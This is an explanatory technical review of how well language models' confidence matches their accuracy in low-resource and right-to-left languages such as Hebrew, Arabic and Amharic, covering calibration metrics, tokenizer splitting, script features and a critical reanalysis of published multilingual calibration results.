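# Confidence calibration of language models in low-resource scripts and right-to-left languages

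## Calibration, scripts and tokens: what the question asks

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns, or states in words, that its answer is correct. The model is calibrated when its confidence roughly matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

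People and programs use a model's confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or pass it on. Researchers study this confidence mostly in English, which is an easy case for several reasons. English has more training text than other languages, it runs from left to right, and tokenizers (programs that cut text into the units a model reads) leave most common English words whole. Hebrew and Arabic have less training text and run from right to left, and tokenizers have often cut their words into small pieces. Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, runs from left to right but has its own script, Ge'ez, which many tokenizers break into single bytes. The question is whether a model's confidence is less reliable in such languages, especially on tasks about letters, words and positions, and whether safety and honesty tests written mainly in English would detect the problem.

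### Measuring calibration

The standard measures need two numbers for each answer: the confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

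Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%, so the gap is 20 points. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0% = 12%.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers usually also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 78% − 66%, again 12 points. The two figures match only because accuracy didn't exceed mean confidence in any bin. If 36 of the 40 cautious answers had been right, accuracy would have been 78% and overconfidence zero, but ECE would have doubled to 24%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Other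 researchers divide the range differently and seldom say why, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

A worse problem for work across languages is that a model can have a low ECE while performing no better than chance. If a model guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence every time, it is right about a quarter of the time, so its ECE is close to zero. But its confidence scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, because they are all the same. A model that performs poorly in a language, and spreads its probability evenly as a result, could therefore look better calibrated in that language than in English.

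The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting each answer's true chance of being right. The 100 answers above score 0.246. The guesser scores about 0.19, better than the model that got two thirds of its answers right, because a wrong answer at 25% confidence adds very little squared error. The Brier score is fair for comparing two confidence signals on the same answers, but much less fair for comparing a language where a model does well with one where it does badly.

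AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The guesser's AUROC is 50%, which is no better than chance. The model in the worked example scores only about 55%, because it gave most of its wrong answers the same 90% confidence as most of its right ones. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so adding five points to the confidence of every answer leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling, a repair that divides a model's output scores by one fitted number, mainly changes that level. Users therefore need studies to report both ECE and AUROC.

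Accuracy also affects these comparisons because models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions in English and found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current minimum age, then stated the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, mean confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, calculated from life tables, was 9.6%. On easy versions, the models tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. A model that finds Hebrew questions harder will therefore probably be more overconfident in Hebrew, even if the script itself doesn't affect its confidence.

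### Five ways of reading confidence

A multiple-choice question offers the simplest reading, the probability the model assigns to the letter of the option it picks. For a written answer, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, the units that the model writes one after another. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$, given the question and the tokens already written. An answer of $T$ tokens then has the probability

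$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

and because long answers have more factors, many researchers take the $T$-th root to correct for length.

Tokenization directly affects this measure. If a model is 50% sure of a one-word answer and the word is a single token, its probability is 50%. If the word takes eight tokens, and the first settles which word it will be, the other seven may each have a probability close to 1. The plain product is still about 50%, but its eighth root is 92%. Without the length correction, splitting a word into more tokens can lower the score instead. Eight tokens at 95% each multiply to 66%, while a single token at 95% would score 95%. This is arithmetic, not a finding about any model, but it means that a gap between English and Amharic on this measure could come partly from the measure itself.

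A researcher can also have the model judge its own answer. In this method, usually called *P(True)*, the researcher shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". In the version that *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes, the model sees its full response, not only the short final answer. Another method, stated confidence, needs no access to probabilities. The same paper prompts the model for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain") and divides it by 100. The last method measures agreement between samples. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of samples that agree as the confidence.

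These measures of confidence can disagree about the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons in which stated confidence outperformed sampled probabilities, token probabilities did best on less common questions, and agreement between samples outperformed stated confidence. It adds that the best measure can depend on how the comparison is made, even when the answers stay fixed. The claim that a model is "worse calibrated in Arabic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure of confidence. Stated confidence matters most to someone using a chat product, who sees only the text. A system with access to token probabilities can use the other measures.

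### How tokenizers divide text

Most current models use byte-pair encoding or a similar method. The developer starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent English words end up whole, while words from a language with little text in that body stay in pieces because few of their pairs were frequent enough to merge. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer falls back to the bytes that encode it. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Hebrew or Arabic letter two, and a Ge'ez character three.

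The average number of tokens per word has the name fertility. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, a set of tests about letters and words, measured it on simple stories in eight languages and averaged over the tokenizers of five families of open models. Five of the languages show the range:

| Language | Script | Direction | Characters per word | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | left to right | 4.04 | 1.32 |
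| Russian | Cyrillic | left to right | 5.06 | 2.36 |
| Arabic | Arabic | right to left | 4.63 | 2.43 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | left to right | 3.66 | 2.80 |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | left to right | 3.71 | 7.69 |

An Amharic word has slightly fewer characters than an English one but nearly six times as many tokens. Amharic averages about two tokens per character, and three where the tokenizer falls all the way back to bytes. Arabic is split about as heavily as Russian, so right-to-left scripts are not necessarily split badly.

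Hebrew is not among the eight languages. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) describes a Hebrew model built on one from the French company Mistral. It reports that Mistral's original tokenizer used 5.81 tokens per Hebrew word, or about one per letter, and that adding 1,000 Hebrew tokens to the vocabulary more than halved that number. *Introducing DictaLM* (2023) reports 1.1 tokens per Hebrew character for OpenAI's older GPT-3, compared with roughly 1.3 tokens per word for a tokenizer trained on Hebrew. *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization*, by Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues (2025), reports that the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 2,300 Hebrew tokens. In their experiments, a Hebrew-only tokenizer with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens used 2.14 tokens per word, so GPT-4o probably uses around two.

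These figures go out of date quickly. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of an Arabic word that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into eleven tokens and Llama 3.1's splits into larger pieces. On Arabic news text, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, counted 4.01 tokens per word for GPT-4, 1.76 for GPT-4o, and a little over two for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Tokenization of Amharic has improved in some models and hardly at all in others. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that GPT-5's tokenizer used 8.97 tokens per Amharic word, against 1.22 per English word. The Amharic figure was only about two and a half times the English one with Google's Gemma 4, and about three times with Meta's Llama 4. A calibration result for Amharic therefore depends partly on the vocabulary of the model's tokenizer.

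In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen3 tokenizer to compare token counts for the same texts in 111 languages. Languages with less data had higher token counts, but script was the stronger predictor. Hindi has plenty of text, yet it took over four times as many tokens as English and far more than many Latin-script languages with much less data.

Heavy splitting is not obviously bad for letter tasks either. When the English word "there" is one token, the model receives a single number that doesn't contain the five letters, so it must have learned the spelling some other way. When a tokenizer splits a word into letters, the model receives each one separately. Splitting into bytes gives it fragments of letters that it has to group, though in a regular pattern. Edman and colleagues found that the best models were close to perfect on such tasks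 in Amharic.

Fertility is also a flawed measure for comparing languages, because the amount of meaning in a word varies between them. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, advises using it to compare tokenizers within one language and warns against using it across languages. Mehta and colleagues avoided the problem by counting tokens for the same translated text. Somide also used translated text but divided one language's tokens per word by another's. The resulting ratio overstates the burden for any language that, like Hebrew, needs fewer words than English for the same sentence.

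### Words, vowels and roots in Hebrew and Arabic

Zeldes (2018), in *A Characterwise Windowed Approach to Hebrew Morphological Segmentation*, gives an eight-letter Hebrew word that means "and that they found him". The first two letters are the prefixes for "and" and "that", and the last two mean "him", all written without spaces. At one token per letter, the word takes eight tokens. The five English words would take six or seven at the average rate in the table, so the real difference is far smaller than 5.81 against 1.32 suggests. The attached prefixes also make questions about words ambiguous. The "third word" of a Hebrew sentence may be the third string between spaces, or a different item if "and" counts as a word.

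Both scripts are abjads, in which the letters stand mainly for consonants and the reader supplies most of the vowels. Small marks above and below the letters can show the vowels, but ordinary text omits them. A few letters can stand for either a consonant or a vowel. In the eight-letter word above, the Hebrew letter vav is the consonant of "and" at the start and the vowel *u* at the end. So one spelling can have many readings. Zeldes cites a string of four letters that can mean "in their shadow", "in the photographer" or "their onion", among others, and the reader has to choose from context.

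That ambiguity affects calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty in the input, as when a question has several valid answers, from uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge. Standard calibration measures treat the two alike. If a test asks what an isolated Hebrew word means and its key accepts one reading, it is reasonable for a model to spread its probability over three readings, and a model that is sure of one may lose points only because the key lists another. Letter tasks mostly avoid this problem, since the third letter of the word is the same under every reading.

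Counting letters in Hebrew and Arabic raises some small problems of its own. Five Hebrew letters change shape at the end of a word, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives each final form its own number. A program that counts the letter mem by searching for the ordinary form will therefore miss a final one. Arabic letters also change shape with position, but the different shapes of a letter share one number. In both scripts, a scorer may count a vowel mark as a separate character or as part of its letter. Edman and colleagues count a letter with its marks as one character. If a question and its answer key follow different conventions, the resulting error affects the measured accuracy and therefore the ECE.

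Hebrew and Arabic also build words by interleaving a root, usually three consonants that carry the core meaning, with a pattern of vowels and sometimes other consonants. The Arabic root k-t-b has to do with writing, and one pattern turns it into *maktub*, "written". Tokenizers split text only into consecutive pieces, so they cannot isolate a root whose letters are not adjacent. Gazit and colleagues show a small Hebrew tokenizer splitting *la'avod*, "to work", after its second letter. The root consists of the second, third and fifth letters, so the split separates its first letter from the other two.

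A capable model can work with Arabic words even when its tokenizer splits them heavily. Alakeel and colleagues asked seven models to apply Arabic patterns to invented roots, which no model could have memorised. GPT-4, which splits Arabic most heavily of the seven, succeeded 92% of the time. ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model that needs only 1.24 tokens per word, succeeded 20% of the time. The models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so the comparison cannot show that splitting is harmless.

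### Storage order and screen order

For a model that reads text, the direction of writing mostly doesn't matter to questions about position, because Unicode stores characters in what it calls logical order. *Bidirectional Rendering*, from the web standards body W3C, explains this as roughly the order in which people speak and type them. Software then rearranges the characters for the screen, but "only the display is affected" (Unicode Consortium, 2025). A Hebrew word therefore reaches the tokenizer with its first letter first, as an English word does.

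The Hebrew word *shalom* ("peace") has four letters, stored in memory in the order shin, lamed, vav, mem. On the screen, shin is at the far right and mem at the far left. The third letter is vav, but someone who counts from the left edge of the screen gets lamed. A text model has no screen, so if it answers "lamed", the error would not come from misreading the layout. The model may have miscounted, or it may have learned a habit of reversing right-to-left words from its training text.

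Writing direction can still affect a text model in a few ways. The words "left" and "right" in a question refer to a display that the model does not have. Numbers keep the most significant digit on the left even inside Hebrew and Arabic text, so a line with numbers runs in both directions on the screen. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the order in memory still essentially follows the typing, but a person who writes or checks test items by eye can get the positions wrong. Some texts also contain invisible characters that control the display. Under the Unicode standard, software should ignore these characters when comparing text, and a scoring program that doesn't could mark a correct answer wrong. Unlike a text model, a model that reads a photograph or a screenshot receives the letters in screen order.

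### Three possible causes

If a model is worse calibrated in Hebrew than in English, there are at least three possible explanations, each with different predictions.

Scarce data is the simplest explanation. On this account, a model that has read less Hebrew knows less and makes more mistakes, but its confidence doesn't fall as much as its accuracy. This should happen on every kind of question, including trivia, and equally in low-resource languages written in Latin letters. If tokenization is the cause, the effect should be narrower, with the worst calibration on tasks about the tokens themselves. It should also change when a developer gives the same language a better vocabulary. If writing direction is the cause, calibration should be worse in Arabic than in a left-to-right language with similar training data and tokenization. Russian is close to Arabic in tokens per word, but models have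 more Russian text to learn from.

Researchers have not separated the effects of data and tokenization even for the simpler question of how well models predict text. Arnett and Bergen, in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), asked why models do worse on languages like Turkish, which string many endings together, than on languages like English. The gap shrank most when the training sets were equal in size, after adjusting for the extra bytes that some languages and scripts need for the same content. They concluded that the amount of data explains the difference. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), object that Arnett and Bergen averaged over groups of dissimilar languages and compared prediction scores that are not on a common scale, because the models had different tokenizers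 and test texts. Neither paper measures confidence in answers, so the dispute doesn't settle anything about calibration, but it does show that researchers must hold many factors constant before they can attribute a difference to one cause.

The cleanest design would keep the language the same and change only the script. Somide's data include Bambara, a West African language, in both Latin letters and the N'Ko alphabet. GPT-5's tokenizer uses 2.41 tokens per word for the Latin version and 10.86 for the N'Ko version. But N'Ko is also written from right to left, and far less text exists in it, so switching scripts changes all three possible causes at once.

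## Multiple-choice tests across languages

Most evidence on calibration across languages comes from multiple-choice tests, because researchers can check accuracy against the answer key and use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. The main studies, from 2022 on, all find that this confidence is less reliable outside English. The size of the difference is harder to determine, because some of the most striking figures partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers.

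### Models trained on English tasks

Early studies took a model trained on text in many languages, trained it further on a task in English, and tested how well the skill carried over to the same task in other languages. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) did this with two models, mBERT and XLM-R, on four tasks with fixed answer labels. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R's ECE was 7.3% in English and averaged 13.3% in the other languages, with Swahili the worst at 19.1%. ECE was lower in English for all eight pairings of model and task, though in one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.

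They then compared each language's ECE with the amount of XLM-R's training text in that language, the similarity of its grammar to English, and the share of tokens it has in common with English. On three of the four tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.93, so languages with more training text or a closer resemblance to English had lower ECE. Token overlap depends partly on script, since Arabic and English words share hardly any tokens. But each task covered only six to fifteen languages, too few to separate the effects of three factors that tend to be correlated.

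In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) tested questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. Because these questions have no fixed options, they took each model's 10 or 20 most probable answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. On 1,190 questions in twelve languages, the average ECE of five models was 7.3% in English, about 18% across the other languages and 21.2% in Arabic. Greater grammatical distance from English again correlated with higher ECE (0.56 to 0.77), and a larger share of the training text correlated with lower ECE (−0.31 to −0.72). ECE did not consistently follow script, though. Chinese had an ECE of 14.0%, the same as Spanish, while Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, had 20.2%, nearly as high as Arabic.

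The models in both studies had learned the task from English examples, which gave English an advantage it may not have in a general-purpose chat model.

### Eight model families, fifteen languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, removed that advantage by putting eight worked examples in the test language into every prompt. The 2026 revision covers models from eight families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers used two human-translated tests with four options per question. MMMLU covers academic and professional subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele covers reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. For MMMLU, they drew 1,000 questions at random in each language and computed ECE with ten bins. MMMLU includes Arabic, but Hebrew appears only in Belebele, and neither test is about letters or positions.

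The MMMLU results, in percent, with the average of the 14 other languages beside English:

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, others | AUROC, English | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
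| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Meta's LLaMA3 has by far the largest gap in ECE, which is five times higher outside English than in English. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost no gap, and Olmo3 has a slightly lower ECE outside English, mainly because it is so badly calibrated in English. All eight models had a lower AUROC outside English, by 6 to 16 points, meaning they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Increasing model size doesn't seem to solve this, since a LLaMA3 model with 70 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 65.2% over the same languages, against 64.1% for the small one.

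Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate the margin of error. The 95% intervals for English and the other languages are separate for ECE in five models (LLaMA3, Aya, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek) and for AUROC in every model except Olmo3. The intervals account only for the choice of questions, so a different set of fourteen languages could give a different average.

The researchers attribute the size of the ECE gap to how much multilingual text a model was trained on. Their best evidence comes from two Qwen models. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages and has a gap of 5.5 points, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and has a gap of 1.6. That comparison is suggestive, but the AUROC gap did not shrink, at 8.1 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.9 in Qwen3. Whatever changed between the two models brought the level of confidence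 closer to accuracy in other languages, but did not make Qwen3's confidence any better, relative to English, at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On Belebele, which allows a broader comparison, LLaMA3's confidence tended to be more useful in languages with more text online. Meta hasn't released the model's training data, so Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as a stand-in. Across languages, this share had a rank correlation of −0.59 with LLaMA3's Brier score and 0.66 with its AUROC. Part of the Brier correlation probably reflects the model's higher accuracy in languages with a larger share, since the Brier score tends to fall as accuracy rises above one half. Zhou and colleagues report no correlation for ECE.

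### Too cautious or too sure

LLaMA3 and Aya err in opposite directions. In English, LLaMA3 had a mean confidence of 58.8% and an accuracy of 61.2%. In the other languages, it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an average accuracy of 41.2%. A program that rejected answers with a confidence below 50% would have discarded 89% of LLaMA3's right answers in Arabic, compared with 26% in English.

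Aya, Cohere's multilingual model, had a mean confidence of 76.9% across all 15 languages but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It was overconfident in English too. LLaMA3's results show that the hard–easy effect from the previous section, which predicts overconfidence wherever a model does badly, isn't a reliable guide.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the contrast. Meta did this mostly in English, so on this account LLaMA3 learned to match its confidence to its accuracy only in English, whereas Cohere focused more on covering many languages than on calibration. This is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it by measuring the same models before and after post-training.

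### Arabic, and scripts in general

The Arabic results depend heavily on the model. These are the six models for which the paper gives figures by language, in percent, with English before the slash and Arabic after it:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 61.2 / 38.2 | 4.6 / 33.1 | 80.4 / 61.0 |
| Aya | 57.4 / 45.2 | 20.7 / 28.4 | 74.7 / 71.5 |
| Mistral | 54.0 / 4.5 | 23.9 / 41.2 | 73.8 / 64.9 |
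| Qwen2.5 | 65.6 / 54.9 | 15.8 / 14.3 | 78.2 / 67.2 |
| Phi | 73.1 / 36.5 | 20.5 / 30.2 | 71.1 / 52.7 |
| DeepSeek | 47.1 / 26.4 | 9.1 / 32.7 | 66.2 / 55.3 |

LLaMA3 was very poorly calibrated in Arabic, but Qwen2.5 had a slightly lower ECE in Arabic than in English. The anonymous workshop version of *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) also covers Babel, a model built for wide language coverage. Babel's ECE in Arabic was 5.1%, lower than in Spanish, French or German. So neither Arabic script nor its direction necessarily leads to a high ECE. But Qwen2.5's confidence was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers in Arabic, with an AUROC 11 points lower than in English.

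Zhou and colleagues also average the results by script, but they make an error in grouping the languages. Their list correctly puts Swahili and Yoruba under Latin script, yet the printed averages can be reproduced only by counting both as non-Latin. For Aya, the printed ECE is somewhat higher for non-Latin scripts (26.9%) than for Latin ones (25.9%). Moving the two languages to the right group reverses the order, with 25.5% for non-Latin scripts and 27.0% for Latin ones, and leaves the AUROC of the two groups practically equal. For LLaMA3, the correction widens the gap. ECE rises from 27.4% to 31.2% for non-Latin scripts and stays at about 16% for Latin ones, while AUROC is 59% for non-Latin scripts and 69% for Latin ones. On the same test, then, non-Latin scripts are associated with much worse calibration in LLaMA3 but not in Aya.

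### ECE values that cannot be right

The Brier score limits how large ECE can be, so the two can serve as a check on each other. In each bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is the average of the differences $y_i - p_i$. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so ECE is never larger than the average absolute difference. The square of an average, in turn, is never larger than the average of the squares. Together these give

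$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|p_i-y_i|\right)^{2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 \;=\; \text{BS}$$

whatever bins the researcher chooses.

For Mistral in Bengali, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 49.7% and a Brier score of 11.7%. These figures can't both follow the standard definitions, under which the square of the ECE can't exceed the Brier score. A Brier score of 11.7% would limit the ECE to about 34%. Ten of the 90 combinations of model and language break this rule, all with an accuracy below 14%.

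The problem seems more likely to lie in the ECE figures. Mistral got one Bengali question in 1,000 right, so its accuracy was about zero in every bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin was about equal to the mean confidence there. Weighting the bins by size, as the standard formula requires, would give an ECE close to the model's mean confidence. Averaging them without weights would give about 50% if every bin contained at least one answer, because that is the average midpoint of ten bins between 0 and 1. The reported 49.7% is consistent with unweighted averaging, as is DeepSeek's 49.1% in Korean, where its accuracy was 1.1%.

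Aya's figures suggest the same problem. Standard ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Aya's mean confidence was 76.9% and its average accuracy was 46.2%, a difference of 31 points, but its reported average ECE is 26.4%. Unweighted bins would explain both anomalies, but this is only a guess, because Zhou and colleagues cite the standard measure.

If the guess is correct, it affects far more than ten results. A bin with three answers would count as much as a bin with 600, so a few answers at unusual confidence levels could dominate the score. LLaMA3's Chinese result looks like an example. Its accuracy was 23.1% and its mean confidence 23.2%, but its ECE was 41.9%, the highest of its 15 languages. The researchers attribute this to the collapse in accuracy and note that the confidence scores cluster at a similar level. But answers that cluster around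 23% confidence and are right 23% of the time should have an ECE near zero, like the guesser in the previous section.

The headline ECE contrast for LLaMA3, 4.6% in English against 23.1% in the other languages, is doubtful for the same reason. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence was 2.5 points in English and 6.7 in the other languages. Errors can cancel in that measure, so the true ECE is probably somewhat higher in both cases, but the results still suggest a gap smaller than a factor of five. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ECE calculation with 5, 15, 20 and 25 bins and found English better calibrated each time, in both LLaMA3 and Aya. The ordering therefore doesn't depend on the number of bins, but this check can't detect a mistake in how the bins were combined.

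### Accuracy below chance

Mistral's accuracy was 4.5% in Arabic, 1.6% in Hindi and 0.1% in Bengali, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that always picked a letter could score this badly only by avoiding the correct one, which would require it to identify the right answers. More likely, Mistral's most probable next token was often not an option letter but something else, perhaps a space or the beginning of a word, and the scoring program marked it wrong. If so, the 4.5% is a very poor measure of Mistral's ability to answer the questions in Arabic.

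LLaMA3's mean confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. If the probabilities of four options add up to one, the largest must be at least 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to tokens other than the four letters. The paper is inconsistent about this, first defining confidence over the options alone and later over the model's whole vocabulary. Under the second definition, a model can strongly prefer B to A, C and D and still get a low confidence score because half of its probability went to tokens that aren't options. Some of LLaMA3's apparent underconfidence may therefore be uncertainty about how to write the answer. This seems most likely in Japanese, where accuracy exceeded mean confidence by 19 points.

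There is also evidence that LLaMA3's score understates its ability in Chinese. The workshop version of *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that accuracy in Chinese rose from 23.1% to 49.9% when the model's earlier layers were also used to choose the answer. Accuracy did not rise by more than seven points in any other language.

Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include such cases. These make up 15 of the 84 non-English results for the six models with separate figures. Mistral's accuracy is at or below chance in half of the non-English languages, including every one with a non-Latin script.

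English also did better than the other languages on accuracy, ECE, AUROC and Brier score under two other scoring methods, tested with LLaMA3 on 200 questions in each of 14 languages. One method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option's full text and compares the totals. The other lets the model write a few tokens, finds the option's letter in them, and takes the probability of that letter at the first position.

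| Scoring method | Accuracy, English / others | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 61.2 / 41.5 | 4.6 / 23.1 | 80.4 / 64.1 |
| Full option text | 39.5 / 31.4 | 20.1 / 27.0 | 59.7 / 54.1 |
| Letter in written output | 40.5 / 27.0 | 6.7 / 12.2 | 76.1 / 49.6 |

These checks are weaker than they look. With written output, LLaMA3's average accuracy outside English was 27%, barely above chance, and its AUROC was at chance, so the researchers' own warning nearly applies to their check. The full-text method doesn't correct for length, which matters most in languages that the tokenizer splits heavily, where small differences in wording can add many tokens. Both methods also lowered accuracy in English by about 20 points. They do support the direction of the gap, which was the same when LLaMA3 wrote its answers freely. But the ECE gap varied from 5.5 to 18.5 points depending on the method,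 so none of these values is a good estimate of its size.

### The gap without the failed languages

With the separate figures, we can follow the researchers' warning and leave out every language in which a model scored 25% or less. The table shows English's advantage over the average of the other languages, in percentage points, before and after leaving them out.

| Model | Languages left out | ECE gap, before / after | AUROC gap, before / after |
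|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 1 | 18.5 / 17.5 | 16.3 / 15.6 |
| Aya | 0 | 6.1 / 6.1 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Mistral | 7 | 10.3 / 1.8 | 10.1 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.5 / 3.5 | 8.1 / 4.5 |
| Phi | 2 | 6.6 / 3.3 | 13.7 / 9.8 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 17.1 / 10.2 | 9.1 / 5.4 |

Mistral's ECE gap almost disappears, and those of Qwen2.5 and Phi shrink considerably. The weighting problem may still affect the remaining ECE values. I would give the most weight to the AUROC gap because AUROC uses no bins and the gap persists in all six models, at 4 to 16 points. The paper has no separate figures for Qwen3 and Olmo3.

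Part of the AUROC gap reflects more guessing rather than a weaker ability to recognise which questions the model can answer. On a multiple-choice test some right answers are lucky guesses, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose a model can answer some questions, guesses the rest at random among four options, and always has higher confidence when it isn't guessing. At LLaMA3's English accuracy of 61.2%, such a model would answer 48% of the questions without guessing and have an AUROC of 89%. At LLaMA3's Arabic accuracy of 38.2%, it would answer only 18% without guessing, and its AUROC would be 73%. Guessing alone would therefore lower AUROC by 16 points, and LLaMA3's actual drop was 19.

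The same calculation explains about 5 of the 11 points that Qwen2.5 loses in Arabic. For Aya, it predicts a drop of 8 points, but the actual drop was 3. The calculation is crude because it ignores partial knowledge and the ability to rule out some options. But it suggests that LLaMA3's confidence separates right from wrong Arabic answers poorly mostly because the model can answer so few of the questions without guessing, while Qwen2.5's loss has an additional cause.

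## Separating script, tokenization and reading direction from scarce data

MMMLU includes only one right-to-left language, Arabic, so it can't be used to test whether reading direction contributes to poor calibration. Belebele covers several. A few studies change the script or the tokenizer, but most of them measure only accuracy.

### Right-to-left languages at equal accuracy

The right-to-left languages in Belebele include Hebrew, Persian, Urdu and several kinds of Arabic. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA3 on 400 questions in each language. The model got 87.8% right in English and 77.2% in Hebrew, so a direct comparison of the two would mix any effect of script with the effect of lower accuracy. It makes more sense to compare languages in which the model does about equally well, since this holds the difficulty of the questions and the share of lucky guesses roughly constant. LLaMA3's accuracy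 was above 76% and below 80% in eleven languages, shown here in order of ECE, in percent:

| Language | Script | Direction | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Latin | left to right | 79.2 | 7.3 | 81.6 |
| Macedonian | Cyrillic | left to right | 77.8 | 7.8 | 79.1 |
| Croatian | Latin | left to right | 79.8 | 8.2 | 78.1 |
| Danish | Latin | left to right | 79.8 | 8.2 | 78.8 |
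| Persian | Arabic | right to left | 79.2 | 8.5 | 77.8 |
| Turkish | Latin | left to right | 78.2 | 8.5 | 78.8 |
| Norwegian | Latin | left to right | 79.2 | 9.5 | 77.8 |
| Arabic | Arabic | right to left | 79.5 | 11.8 | 74.2 |
| Korean | Hangul | left to right | 77.8 | 14.5 | 77.9 |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | right to left | 77.2 | 17.2 | 76.9 |
| Chinese | Chinese | left to right | 76.5 | 30.6 | 71.2 |

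Script explains this order a little better than reading direction or the amount of available text. The five languages in Latin script all have an ECE between 7.3% and 9.5%, while the other six range from 7.8% to 30.6%. Direction doesn't explain the order, because Persian, which is read right to left, has the same accuracy and AUROC as Norwegian and a slightly lower ECE. Hebrew, also read right to left, has twice the ECE of Persian, but Chinese is far worse than Hebrew. The amount of available text doesn't explain it either, since Macedonian, with only a couple of million speakers, is near the top and Chinese is at the bottom.

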